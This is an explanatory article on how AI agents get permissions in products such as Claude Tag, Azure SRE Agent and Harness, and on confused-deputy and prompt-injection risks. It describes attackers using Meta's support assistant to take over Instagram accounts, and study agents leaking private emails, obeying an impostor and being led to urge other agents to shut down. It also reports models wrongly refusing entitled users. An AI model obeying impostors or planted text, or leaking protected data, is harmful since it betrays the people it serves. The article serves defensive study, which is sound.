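Microsoft provides different access policies for agents that work autonomously and agents that act on behalf of a user. An autonomous agent uses the permissions of its own identity. When an agent acts for a user through Microsoft's delegated permissions, the intersection rule applies, so the agent can access only what both it and the user are allowed to access. The same agent identity may therefore be able to read a file when working autonomously but not when acting for a junior employee who lacks access to that file. Entra supports both modes, so whoever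 designs the agent chooses between them.

### Borrowing an administrator's permissions

Azure SRE Agent, which helps keep services running on Microsoft's Azure cloud, starts with its own permissions and can borrow someone else's. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, as of June 2026, the agent's creator chooses between two levels of access to selected groups of cloud resources. "Reader" lets the agent examine the resources, and "Privileged" also lets it change them.

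Both levels, even "Reader", also let the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the larger unit that contains the resource groups.

If someone asks a Reader agent to give an application more computing capacity, the agent tries the command with its own identity and Azure denies it. The agent then explains the denial and asks to repeat the command with a person's credentials. Only a user with the SRE Agent Administrator role can agree. The button is labelled "Grant permissions" to distinguish it from "Approve action", which appears when the agent already has enough access and needs only consent.

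If the administrator agrees, the command runs again with the administrator's permissions. In a long investigation, the agent can keep using those permissions until the task ends, but not in another task. Agreeing to one command may therefore cover later ones the administrator hasn't seen.

An ordinary user can ask the agent to do work, but only an administrator can lend it extra access. Over the course of a task, the agent can do anything that either its own identity or the administrator's credentials allow. The user's Azure permissions don't limit the agent.

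Microsoft uses the same procedure for scheduled runs and automatic responses to incidents. The agent proceeds on its own if its identity has enough access, and otherwise asks an administrator for authorisation. If a company chooses "Reader" to keep the agent from changing anything unsupervised, a repair needed overnight may therefore have to wait until an administrator is available to authorise it.

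### An agent with no standing privilege

Harness goes furthest in the other direction. Its agents work inside pipelines, the automated sequences companies use to test and release software. In July 2026, Harness described a rule that an agent "holds no standing privilege of its own", which the system enforces with a temporary key for each run.

In Harness, the agent's author lists the permissions the agent needs, such as running one particular pipeline. When a run starts, Harness checks each permission against the access of whoever triggered it, and refuses to create the key if that person lacks any of them. If the refund agent worked this way, the analyst's run would fail at the start, with a message naming the missing permission. This is stricter than plain intersection, which would let the run go ahead with an agent that could only read sales figures.

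The server checks each of the agent's actions against both the person's access and the key's list. The key normally lasts for minutes and never more than a day, and Harness deletes it when the run ends. The agent can't create, edit or delete things unless its author specifically requested that ability.

Harness says that an agent can never have more access than the person who runs it. Its description supports this for resources inside Harness, but not clearly for outside services. To work in Jira, a system for tracking tasks, the agent uses a connector with a stored credential. A gateway lets the agent call only functions that are on both the connector's list and the agent's list. Neither list depends on what the person running the agent may do in Jira. Someone without a Jira account could apparently have an agent create a task there, if they may run the agent and both lists include the task-creation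 function. In outside services, Harness's agents therefore work much like OpenAI's agents with shared connections.

An account must trigger even an unattended run, and that account's access limits what the agent can do within Harness.

### The products compared

| Product and date | Whose permissions | Who may invoke | Who sets access | When no caller is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Tag (December 2026) | In channels, the agent's own, plus the caller's if the caller allows it; in one-to-one messages, normally the user's | By default, anyone in the channel | Owners and Claude Tag administrators; channel managers in their own channels | Routines use the channel's access |
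| OpenAI workspace agents (April and October 2026) | The caller's or a shared account's, chosen for each application; shared accounts only in Slack | In ChatGPT, people with access to the agent; in Slack, people in the connected channel | The agent's builder, within administrators' limits | The agent generally uses shared connections |
| Microsoft Entra agent identities (June 2026) | The agent's own if autonomous; what both agent and user may do if acting for a user | Depends on the product in which the agent runs | Administrators and the approvers of access packages | The agent uses its own identity |
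| Azure SRE Agent (June 2026) | The agent's own, plus an administrator's for one task if the administrator agrees | Users of the agent; only its administrators can lend permissions | The agent's creator and those who manage access to the cloud resources | The agent uses its own identity and asks an administrator if that isn't enough |
| Harness (July 2026) | Part of the caller's inside Harness; a stored credential's in outside services | People with permission to run the agent | The agent's author, within the caller's access and company policy; administrators for connectors | The account that triggered the run sets the limit inside Harness |

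## Should an agent be able to do more than the person who asked?

In a Claude Tag channel, an employee can have Claude read a code repository that the employee can't open. Harness refuses to start an agent that needs a permission its user lacks. Anthropic wants to keep one person's private access out of a conversation that many people share, while Harness wants to stop people from using an agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

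### The case for letting the agent exceed its caller

Anthropic's argument starts from how long agents now work alone. Anthropic estimates that the length of task an agent can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. The longer a task runs, the less the original request determines what the agent does. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to watch a payments service and repair it if it fails. If the service fails two weeks later, the agent has to choose a repair based on the state of the service at that moment. The engineer's own permissions are a poor guide to which repairs the company would want.

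Anthropic also argues that when several people steer one agent, no single person's permissions are always the right ones. Curity, which sells access-control software, criticises much of Claude Tag in *AI Agent Access Control* but accepts both arguments. It adds that if an agent's access depended on who was present, that access would change whenever someone joined or left, and people could exploit this. For example, an analyst who wanted a refund might get one just by inviting the head of support into the channel.

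Fixed access is also easier to predict. If fifty people share a channel and each person's permissions limit the agent differently, an administrator may have to understand fifty sets of permissions, and a task that works for one colleague may fail for another.

AuthZed's *Agent authorization*, also from a vendor, describes another problem with running an agent on a narrowed version of one employee's permissions. If that employee moves to another team or leaves, the agent loses access it needs, and a customer service process may stop although nobody decided to stop it. AuthZed compares this to early Google employees who ran critical systems on their own desktop computers, and whose systems broke when they went on holiday.

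None of this shows that a junior analyst should be able to get refunds through the agent. The better argument for that is that employees can get a task done without holding the general permission it requires, which is also the reasoning behind setuid and AWS Service Catalog.

### The case for a ceiling at the caller's level

Because the intersection rule gives callers nothing they don't already have, a company can work out what an employee is able to bring about from that employee's own grants. Without the ceiling, it also has to know every agent the employee can invoke. If those agents hold the sets of grants A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, the employee may be able to use anything in

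C ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

This set can grow when an administrator gives one of the agents another permission, or when a colleague adds the employee to a channel. A review of the analyst's own account would show two read permissions and nothing about refunds.

Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, uses the term "authorization laundering" for getting an agent to do something the person asking could not do directly. Borah, who works for the security company Akto, gives the example of a product manager who has Claude undo a software release that the manager does not have the access to undo.

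Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) reports a test with pay data. Okta, which sells identity management, set up three permissions: to read one's own salary, to read everyone's, and to change anyone's. Charlie, an engineer, could read only his own. Alice, who plans pay, could read everyone's, and Bob, the finance chief, held all three. Each used an agent that asked for progressively more access.

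Okta first ran the requests with the agent registered as an ordinary service application that had access to all three permissions. The system issued Charlie's agent a key for reading and changing every salary, and let Alice's agent change them too. Okta then ran the requests again after giving the agent a separate identity and having the system check the user's permissions as well. This time the system refused every request that went beyond what the user could do, while Bob's agent still got everything it requested.

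The escalation in the first run resulted from how Okta configured the service application. Allowing the application to read only a user's own salary would have stopped Charlie's agent from getting more, but it would also have stopped Bob's. The ceiling lets one agent serve people of different rank without giving junior people the access it needs to serve senior ones.

Limiting an agent to the permissions of the person who asked also reduces the damage when someone tricks it. Okta warns about prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The planted text could turn Charlie's request to see his own pay into an export of everyone's. The agent might attempt the export, but it would fail because Charlie has no right to that data.

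Limiting an agent to its user's permissions protects a company much less when the user has broad access. Okta cites an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent found an overly broad stored key and deleted a production database in seconds. That limit would have prevented the deletion only if the user lacked permission to delete the database. For this reason, Harness argues that even a perfectly isolated agent is a liability if it has more access than its task requires.

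An agent's own permissions have to limit what it can do for senior employees. WorkOS's *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026) describes an agent that looks for new customers and may read customer records and send email. A sales vice-president who can also change records and billing can't use the agent to do so, and a support representative who may only read customer records can't use it to send email.

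Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. WorkOS sells tools for the permission ceiling it recommends, Okta compared its own product with a set-up it advises against, and Harness is describing one of its own features. Anthropic sells the agent whose access it defends. AuthZed tells readers to be sceptical of anyone who offers such advice, including AuthZed. Testing the rule on particular cases is therefore more useful than counting the companies that support it.

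### When a junior analyst asks for a refund

Under the intersection rule, the refund agent from the earlier example can only read sales figures when it acts for the analyst, so it refuses the refund. This prevents privilege escalation, but the customer who paid twice still doesn't get their money back.

Those two results can't be separated, because the rule excludes exactly the access that the analyst hoped to gain.

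The company could fix this by giving the analyst permission to issue refunds. But the analyst could then issue them without the agent, so a rule meant to stop employees from gaining power would have led the company to give one of them more.

A narrower grant avoids the problem. Suppose the company replaces the agent's general refund permission with permission to run refund_duplicate, the fixed procedure that refunds only duplicate charges under $50. It gives the analyst the same permission. Then:

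C = {read sales figures, read support tickets, run refund_duplicate}

A = {read sales figures, read customer records, run refund_duplicate}

A ∩ C = {read sales figures, run refund_duplicate}

The agent now does nothing for the analyst that the analyst couldn't do alone, and the refund still goes through because the procedure has the extra permissions. A company therefore loses little by adopting the intersection rule for tasks it can write down in advance, but it loses much more for open-ended work, such as investigating an unfamiliar fault.

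### When three callers share a channel

Suppose the analyst is in a channel with a support worker, who may read support tickets and customer records, and the head of support, who holds all four of the original grants. The agent has its original three grants. To apply the intersection rule, the company has to decide who counts as the caller.

| How the company applies the rule | What the agent may do |
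|---|---|
| Check the person who sent the request | For the analyst, read sales figures; for the support worker, read customer records; for the head of support, all three |
| Allow only what everyone present may do | Nothing |
| Allow what anyone present may do | Read sales figures, read customer records, issue refunds |

Curity and Borah recommend checking the sender's permissions, and the other two options don't work here. If the company allows only what everyone in the channel may do, the agent becomes useless, because the only grant all three people share is for support tickets, which the agent can't read. The analyst can get refunds whenever the head of support is in the channel if the company instead allows anything that at least one person there may do.

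Even that check becomes difficult in a conversation. Suppose the head of support asks the agent to refund every duplicate charge from last week, and the analyst replies with the number of a charge the agent missed. If the reply is a new request, the system should refuse it. If it is information that helps with the original request, the agent may use it, and the analyst has then influenced a refund. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that information can properly affect an agent's decision without giving its source any authority. To separate influence from authority, a system has to record where each piece of information came from and how that source may influence the agent.

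Checking the sender also doesn't control who sees the answer. If the head of support asks for a customer's record, the check succeeds, and the agent posts the record where the analyst can read it. Borah treats this as a separate problem from access and recommends that companies check the audience before the agent posts.

Claude Tag already limits Claude's access when outsiders are present. Anthropic says that, by default, Claude doesn't answer in a channel that includes a Slack guest, such as a contractor allowed into only particular channels. An administrator can instead let Claude answer with reduced access while a guest is there, much as it does in channels shared with another company. If a guest joins during a conversation, the next message from an employee in that thread restarts the conversation with reduced access. Also reducing access when junior employees are present would protect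 more information, but Claude could then do less for their senior colleagues.

### When nobody is asking

A scheduled task has no caller, so the intersection rule has no C. If the company treats the missing caller as someone with no permissions, the agent can't do anything. If it leaves C out of the formula, the agent can use everything in A.

WorkOS supports both kinds of run. A "delegated" agent acts for a signed-in user under the intersection rule. When the user's session ends, the agent can't renew its access, so it stops within five minutes in WorkOS's example and within an hour at most. An "autonomous" agent has no user and gets its full set of permissions. A company that wants an agent to work all night therefore has to use an autonomous run, which isn't limited to the caller's permissions.

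This difference can let someone get around the ceiling. An analyst whose refund request fails might schedule the same task for later, when it would run unattended with the agent's full permissions. A company that uses the intersection rule therefore has to control who can create unattended runs at least as carefully as who can issue refunds. In WorkOS's system, the customer's own server starts every session, so the customer can apply that control there.

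A company could instead limit a scheduled task to the permissions of whoever created it, but it would then have to choose when to check them. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed work can outlast the approvals under which an agent prepared it, which is an argument for checking when the task runs. For a similar reason, WorkOS recalculates a delegated agent's permissions every few minutes, so the agent loses access soon after its user does. This is useful when the company has dismissed the user, but it can also stop nightly refunds that are still needed when the head of support, who scheduled them, moves to another department. AuthZed describes this weakness.

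### Guidance from AWS, Microsoft and NIST

According to AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, an agent acting on a person's request must stay within that person's permissions. AWS does not recommend this limit for agents started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent, which it treats as a separate pattern. For both kinds of agent, it recommends the minimum permissions the task requires and keys that expire quickly.

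AWS's Service Catalog does let developers exceed their own permissions, but only to launch products that an administrator has approved in advance. An agent chooses its own steps, so the two positions are consistent.

WorkOS reports two announcements from October 2026 that also support limiting an agent to its user's permissions. Microsoft introduced Dynamic Permissions, which give an agent authority for its current task and let an organisation set a policy that stops the agent from getting authority its user lacks. AWS and the security company Keyfactor published a design in which a tool runs only after a check that the user, the user's signed delegation and the agent all match.

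NIST's definition of least privilege is compatible with either side because it ties permissions to assigned tasks. The agent's task is to issue refunds, so it needs permission to do that whoever asks, but the analyst shouldn't have that permission because issuing refunds isn't part of the analyst's work. If the analyst asks the agent for a refund, what should happen depends on whether the company has made requesting refunds part of the analyst's job.

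### Anthropic's advice on how much access to grant

In the June 2026 article that mentions limiting a channel's access to suit its least-privileged member, Anthropic also says the teams that get the most from Claude give it "generous access from the start" and reduce that access later. It then advises companies to start with basic permissions in a few channels, read the records of what Claude does, and add access one grant at a time.

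Anthropic found in its own use that each system connected to Claude made the others more useful, because Claude could combine a conversation, a document, a support ticket and a database query in one answer. Limiting Claude's access in a channel to what its least-privileged member can access prevents many of these combinations. But Anthropic's observation is about usefulness and doesn't include figures on how often broad access caused harm.

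A company can follow both pieces of advice if everyone in a channel has similar permissions. It could give Claude broad access in a private channel for senior support staff, who can all issue refunds already. If someone then invites the analyst to that channel, the administrator has to reduce Claude's access for everyone, keep the analyst out, or accept that the analyst can issue refunds through Claude.

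Borah recommends starting with read-only permission and adding more when there is evidence of need. But AWS warns about administrators who add a permission each time an agent reports being denied access, without asking whether the agent should have tried to get it. Over time the agent gains broad access that no single review catches. If the agent starts with broad access instead, nobody may get round to reducing it while everything appears to work.

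Anthropic plans an optional "identity-aware overlay" that would limit an agent to the requesting user's permissions, for organisations with more complex clearance rules. Borah wrote in August that the overlay hadn't shipped and advised companies to set up access as if it didn't exist. In early December, Anthropic's documentation still described channel access that doesn't depend on who asked, and there was no sign that the overlay had become available.

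The overlay would stop the analyst from using Claude's repository access or its refund account. Anthropic's description does not cover how the overlay would handle a scheduled task with no requesting user, or a conversation where several people contribute to one request. Anthropic gave these same two situations as reasons for abandoning users' permissions.

### Different rules for reading and changing

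A company doesn't have to apply one rule to everything an agent does. It could limit what the agent reads to what the caller may read, but let the agent make certain changes for anyone who may invoke it, provided that it makes them through fixed procedures. If F is the set of approved procedures, and A_read and C_read are what the agent and the caller may read, the agent may use

(A_read ∩ C_read) ∪ F

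For the analyst, this gives permission to read sales figures and run refund_duplicate. The agent doesn't need to see the customer's record, because the procedure looks up the charge itself and reports only whether it made the refund. Unlike the earlier solution, this one doesn't require a separate grant for the analyst to run the procedure.

Reading calls for the stricter rule because an agent can disclose anything it reads, in any words, and the company can't take the information back. But a fixed procedure can sometimes release a safe part of restricted data. For example, Charlie might want the average salary for engineers, which nobody can calculate without reading individual salaries. A procedure could return the average and refuse to answer for very small groups, because an average for a group of one would reveal that person's salary. The ordinary intersection rule would prevent the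 calculation unless Charlie had permission to run that procedure.

Claude Tag's personal connections add the caller's access to the channel's and don't limit the agent to what the caller can do. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, only a limited number of organisations can use these connections in channels.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, provide a more formal way to combine such rules. Their framework records permissions as a network of links between people, agents and resources. A company keeps its existing rules for people, and the framework adds rules that derive an agent's permissions from theirs. The authors prove that if an agent may do something to a resource, then there is some person for whom all of these are true:

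1. The person may do the same thing to that resource under the company's existing rules.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, possibly through other agents.
3. The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

The proof doesn't require that person to be the current caller. The head of support could delegate the refund permission to the agent, and the company could let the analyst invoke it. The agent would then exceed the analyst's permissions but not those of the head of support. This arrangement falls between the two sides of the dispute because it lets a caller gain access through an agent but doesn't give the agent any power that no employee has.

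The framework doesn't automatically limit an agent to its caller's permissions, because it checks only the agent and the resource. If the analyst and the head of support both delegate to one agent, it can use the head's permissions even when the analyst is asking. To enforce this limit, a company has to give each caller a separate agent identity or add the caller to the check. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary role-based permissions can't express a rule that an agent may use some data only for a particular user in a particular workflow.

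Ibrahim and Li's framework allows separate delegations for reading and making changes. In their example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which lets one agent read design documents and another change code. If a document contains a hidden instruction to publish the company's code, the reading agent may try to follow it but has no permission to publish anything. This protection works only if every attempted action goes through a permission check and the planning agent isn't fooled into giving the coding agent the same instruction.

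Delegation through a person brings back AuthZed's problem, because the agent loses the refund permission if the head of support does. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called VERA that reduces this risk by letting an agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If the finance director had also delegated refunds to the agent, it could keep issuing them after the head of support left.

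The extra checks needn't slow an agent noticeably. Ibrahim and Li tested their framework on artificial company data with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, and the typical check took less than 7 milliseconds. A few much slower checks raised the average time more, to about 2.2 times that of the ordinary system in the largest test.

Checking each action separately still allows harmful combinations. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* notes that even the more flexible rules that consider details such as the user, resource and time normally judge each access independently. An agent could read two permitted files and combine them to reveal something the caller shouldn't know. The same ability produces the useful combinations that Anthropic describes.

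Ordinary software has to enforce whatever mixture a company chooses. AuthZed asked a model to decide whether an executive assistant could buy a flight to Las Vegas, then asked the same question again. The model refused the first time because the request didn't say the flight was for the chief executive, and agreed the second time because the assistant was allowed to book travel. AuthZed accepts that its policy was vague, and suggests using AI to help write rules but not to apply them.

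## Can the caller get the agent's powers simply by asking?

When a model decides whether to allow a request, a caller who is refused can reword the request and try again. Suppose the company lets its refund agent use its own permissions, so that the junior analyst can get a double charge refunded. The analyst then asks for a refund for a friend who paid only once. The payment system can't distinguish the two requests, because both come from the agent's account, which has permission to issue refunds. If the agent can't distinguish them either, the analyst can use the agent's powers for any purpose.

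### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone leads it to use its own powers for a person who lacks them. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper from 1988, describes the accident behind the name. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
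2. The company wanted to know which features of the programming language people used. It changed the compiler to record this in a file called STAT, also in SYSX, and gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.
3. The same directory contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
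5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file.
6. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy found a problem with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse all output to other directories, because users had good reasons to send it there. It couldn't refuse all output to SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to files there. A list of forbidden names would have needed a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was safe until the company gave the compiler a special permission for an unrelated purpose. An administrator who connects an existing agent to one more system takes the same risk.

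Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources but no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Its programmers meant it to write statistics on its own authority and debugging output on the user's. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, so that the system would refuse if the compiler tried to open BILL on the user's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and files weren't the only things that needed protection.

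Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have one for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for BILL couldn't make the compiler write to that file just by typing its name.

### When the program reads ordinary language

The compiler had one dangerous input, the file name. An agent's caller can influence which tool the agent uses, on which record, with what values and how often. The caller can also give reasons, and a model might be swayed by a claim that the head of support approved the request yesterday, which would have no effect on a compiler.

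Tymshare's switching command doesn't help much either. An agent that has only its own permissions can't switch to the caller's, so it can't make a request that fails when the caller lacks permission. Claude Tag has both sets of permissions when someone lets it use personal connections in a channel, but the model then chooses between them as it works, whereas the compiler's programmers could make that choice in advance.

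An agent can let someone exceed their own permissions in three ways. It can take an action that the caller couldn't take, such as the refund for the friend. It can disclose information that the caller couldn't read, such as a customer's record that it quotes when the analyst asks why a refund failed. Or it can follow instructions from someone who isn't the caller. A customer might write in their record's delivery notes that the agent should refund their last ten orders, and the agent might do so when the analyst asks an innocent question about that customer. This is called prompt injection, and the analyst is also a victim of it.

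Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a failure of authorisation as well as a weakness of the model, because it gives text with no authority the authority of the person the agent is working for. Like Zhou and Zhang, they recommend tracking where each piece of information came from as well as who gave authority to whom. Both matter for the customer database, because the agent needs permission to read it and anyone who can write to it can put text in front of the model. Before each refund, the system would therefore check whether the agent may issue it and whether the text that prompted it came from someone entitled to request one.

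### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

Meta gave the public access to an agent with this kind of power. 404 Media reported that in March 2026 the company announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including the ability to reset passwords. Callers had no permission to change anyone else's password, but the system behind the assistant could start a reset for any of those accounts.

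At the end of May, attackers used the assistant to take over accounts including the Obama White House's, dormant since 2017, and a senior US Space Force official's. They asked for help with someone else's account and gave an email address of their own. The system sent that address a message that let them set a new password.

Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of whom lived in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, about six weeks later. According to internal documents cited in Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), about 34,000 accounts were affected. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500.

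In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says the support tool "functioned as intended" and blames the failure on a bug in separate code. That code should have rejected the request if the address the caller gave differed from the one on the account. Meta adds that two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, would have kept the attackers out even after a reset. It also calls its count an upper bound, because the accounts' real owners may have made some of the logins.

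Others described the incident as persuasion. A Reuters analysis, published in the Miami Herald as *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, says the attackers talked the chatbot into giving them access. A researcher told Krebs on Security (2026) that a plausible stranger can trick such chatbots, just as one can trick human support staff.

Meta's explanation fits what outsiders saw. The video attackers circulated showed a plain request, which would get through every time if the comparison was missing. Meta does have an interest in blaming ordinary code, since it was introducing AI agents for businesses at about the same time. If its explanation is right, a more suspicious model might have stopped some attackers, but the comparison would have stopped all who supplied an unfamiliar address. Meta promised to fix the comparison before relaunching the tool.

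This is close to Hardy's case. In both, the caller named a destination, and a program with more power than the caller sent something there. Meta apparently meant to put the check outside the model, which was the right place, but it didn't work. Ordinary code makes a decision predictable, but someone still has to test that the code rejects what it should.

### Two weeks of requests from people who weren't in charge

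The Instagram case concerns one missing check, while *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with very few checks of any kind. The agents had their own email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. They could run commands on their machines without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. Each had an owner who administered it, but other people could also message it. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

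The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked an agent for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine unrelated messages.

Another agent refused to give out a social security number in one of its owner's emails. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number, bank details and medical information. A refund agent might make the same mistake if it refused to give the analyst a customer's address but agreed to summarise the record containing it.

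The agents were also bad at verifying who was asking. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match an owner's. The agent noticed, in the channel where they had already been talking, that the researcher's user number hadn't changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no memory there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It deleted its memory and settings files on request and gave the impostor administrative control.

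In a longer deception, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and so could influence the agent's later actions without asking for each one. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways, and on one of them the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. The agent also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

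Some attacks failed. For example, the agents refused to help forge an email and recognised some attempts at manipulation. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and didn't estimate how often agents fail, so their results don't show how likely an ordinary employee is to succeed. The agents also had much broader powers than a company would normally give an agent that serves many people.

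### Measuring what models disclose

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which is useful for estimating rates. It tested 26 models with simulated users of unequal authority. In one task, the model had to protect something confidential, such as a salary database, and had a list of who was entitled to see it. In some conversations, a user without access falsely claimed to be authorised, applied pressure or used role-play. Others included no attack. Conversations ran for up to ten rounds.

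The privacy score measures how well a model kept information from people who weren't entitled to it, and the utility score measures how well it served people who were. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.2 protected the information completely, but partly by refusing people who should have had it. In a closer analysis of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed protected information to a user without access in 36% of its conversations. GLM-5.3 came closest to both protecting the information and sharing it with the people entitled to it, so the trade-off is more severe for some models than others.

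Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell as the attackers persisted, from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A company that tests an agent only with single questions would miss this decline.

The presence of other people also affected the results, but the effect differed between models. Yang and colleagues repeated the attacks on four models with the attacker alone in the conversation. GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing with others present, leaked in 32% of these conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more reliable. Tests in one-to-one messages are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a shared channel, and vice versa.

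A separate task gave the models conflicting instructions from people with different levels of authority. Yang and colleagues added a verified list of each person's role and authority to the prompt, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points for one of the four models and fell by 5.8 for another. The changes for the other two were small enough to be due to chance. Writing a company's access policy into an agent's instructions can therefore make the agent worse at following that policy.

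Job titles may also affect how models judge authority, even when the models are told who has it. When Yang and colleagues told the models that the person with the most junior title had the greatest authority, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The other three models showed almost no change. If a company puts a junior analyst in charge of a refund queue, the agent might follow instructions from a more senior colleague who has no responsibility for the queue.

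The users in these experiments were simulated, and later models may do better. But a better score would still be an average over attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Employees who are allowed to invoke an agent can usually make repeated attempts.

### What Pluto found in Claude Tag

Claude Tag combines a model's judgement with restrictions outside the model. In July 2026, Pluto Security tested both in a Slack workspace it controlled. Pluto sells security products to companies that use AI and advertises those products at the end of its account, but it reports defences that worked as well as weaknesses.

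Claude could read a private channel only when someone invoked it there. When a non-member asked from another channel for a summary of a private channel, Claude reported that it couldn't find the channel. A member who asked from outside the channel also got nothing, even after supplying its internal ID. Callers therefore couldn't use Claude's membership of a channel to read it from elsewhere, although anyone in a channel could still use the accounts connected to it.

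Memory was less contained. Pluto had one user ask Claude to remember a harmless invented fact in a public channel. A second user who had never belonged to that channel asked about the fact in another public channel and got it word for word, with a link to the original message. Claude later mentioned the fact when answering a question that didn't refer to it, and added that other people had been asking about it. A fact saved in a private channel didn't appear in public ones.

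Claude hadn't broken a rule, because Anthropic designed public-channel memory to work across a workspace. But users could easily misunderstand this, because Claude described the saved note as available to future threads "in this channel". If the head of support asked Claude in a public channel to remember a customer's complaint, the analyst, who can't open any customer record, might learn of it elsewhere. Someone could also plant a false instruction, such as to send refund queries to a wrong address, and Claude would later repeat it to colleagues as fact.

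Claude refused all the harmful instructions that Pluto hid in Slack messages, GitHub bug reports and a code repository's documents. One bug report contained an instruction to set up a daily task. Claude summarised the report, pointed out the instruction and didn't create the task. In another test, Claude refused to carry out a command in a pasted support ticket, even though an administrator's standing instructions said to treat such commands as already approved.

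In the most realistic test, which contained no obvious command, Pluto set up a repository whose bug report template asked for details of the computer's settings, which could expose secrets. Pluto then asked Claude to run some tests and file a report. Claude filed the report without those details and warned that the template looked like an attempt to extract data.

Some of this protection comes from software. The tool that fetches Slack messages labels them as untrusted before the model sees them, and Anthropic's gateway blocked Claude from contacting a website that no rule allowed. But whether Claude follows a hidden instruction depends on the model, which can respond differently to the same text. Pluto tried only a limited set of attacks and gives no success rate. It advises companies to assume that an attack will eventually work.

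The tests also predate the changes that Anthropic had made by December to personal connections, channels shared with other companies, and replies from colleagues who may not invoke Claude. Pluto's successful results therefore don't cover these changes, which bring more private information into shared conversations and let more people add text that the model reads.

Pluto also found in July that users had to connect a personal account before Claude would work in direct messages. By December, employees without a connected account could use Claude's own access in direct messages for up to seven days. A company that relied on the earlier behaviour would therefore need to review what Claude can reach across its whole workspace.

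### Taking the decision away from the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, tried a different way of handling the tasks that Yang and colleagues had designed. (A harness is the software around a model, and the system has the company Harness's name only by coincidence.) It works in four stages:

1. Before the model runs, ordinary code reads the organisation's policy and lists the protected items that each user may see.
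2. More code works out whose instructions take precedence, and whether to grant or refuse each request.
3. The model answers each user in a separate session, without the other users' conversations.
4. Code searches every reply for protected text that its recipient may not see. If it finds any, it replaces the reply with a refusal.

Fan and colleagues tested this with four models. The system met their privacy goal under every access-control attack, and its utility scores were 0.28 to 0.39 higher than those of the standard set-up, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company can therefore keep secrets without many wrongful refusals, because code decides who may see what and the model no longer has to treat every user as suspect.

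The final search has a weakness outside the experiment because it looks for particular words and numbers. That is practical when the organisation knows exactly what it is protecting. If the protected item is a salary of $91,400, the search can find that figure, but it may miss "a little over ninety thousand" unless someone has listed that wording too. It is safer to keep the salary from the model when it is writing to someone who isn't allowed to see that information.

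### A refund agent with fixed limits

The fixed procedure refund_duplicate already puts the decision about double charges into code. The harder case is a goodwill refund, for example when a parcel arrives late and the customer is upset. No program can check whether a complaint deserves $20, so the company wants the agent to use its judgement. It can still give the agent a narrow tool, refund_goodwill, which takes only a charge and an amount. Before paying, the tool checks that:

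1. the charge belongs to one of 200 customer accounts on a fixed list;
2. the amount is no more than $50 and no more than the original charge;
3. the account has had no other goodwill refund that month;
4. the day's goodwill refunds, including this one, come to no more than $200.

The tool then returns the money to the card that paid. It has no input for a destination, so a caller can't redirect the money. Both Hardy's compiler and Meta's support system accepted a destination from the caller and needed a further check to make that safe. Leaving the input out removes the need for the check, but that isn't always possible. For example, someone who has lost access to their old email address may need Meta to send a reset link to a new one.

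Whatever the model decides, the company can now calculate the most it could lose. If n is the number of accounts, r the number of refunds allowed for each account in a month, m the largest refund and D the daily total, then over 30 days

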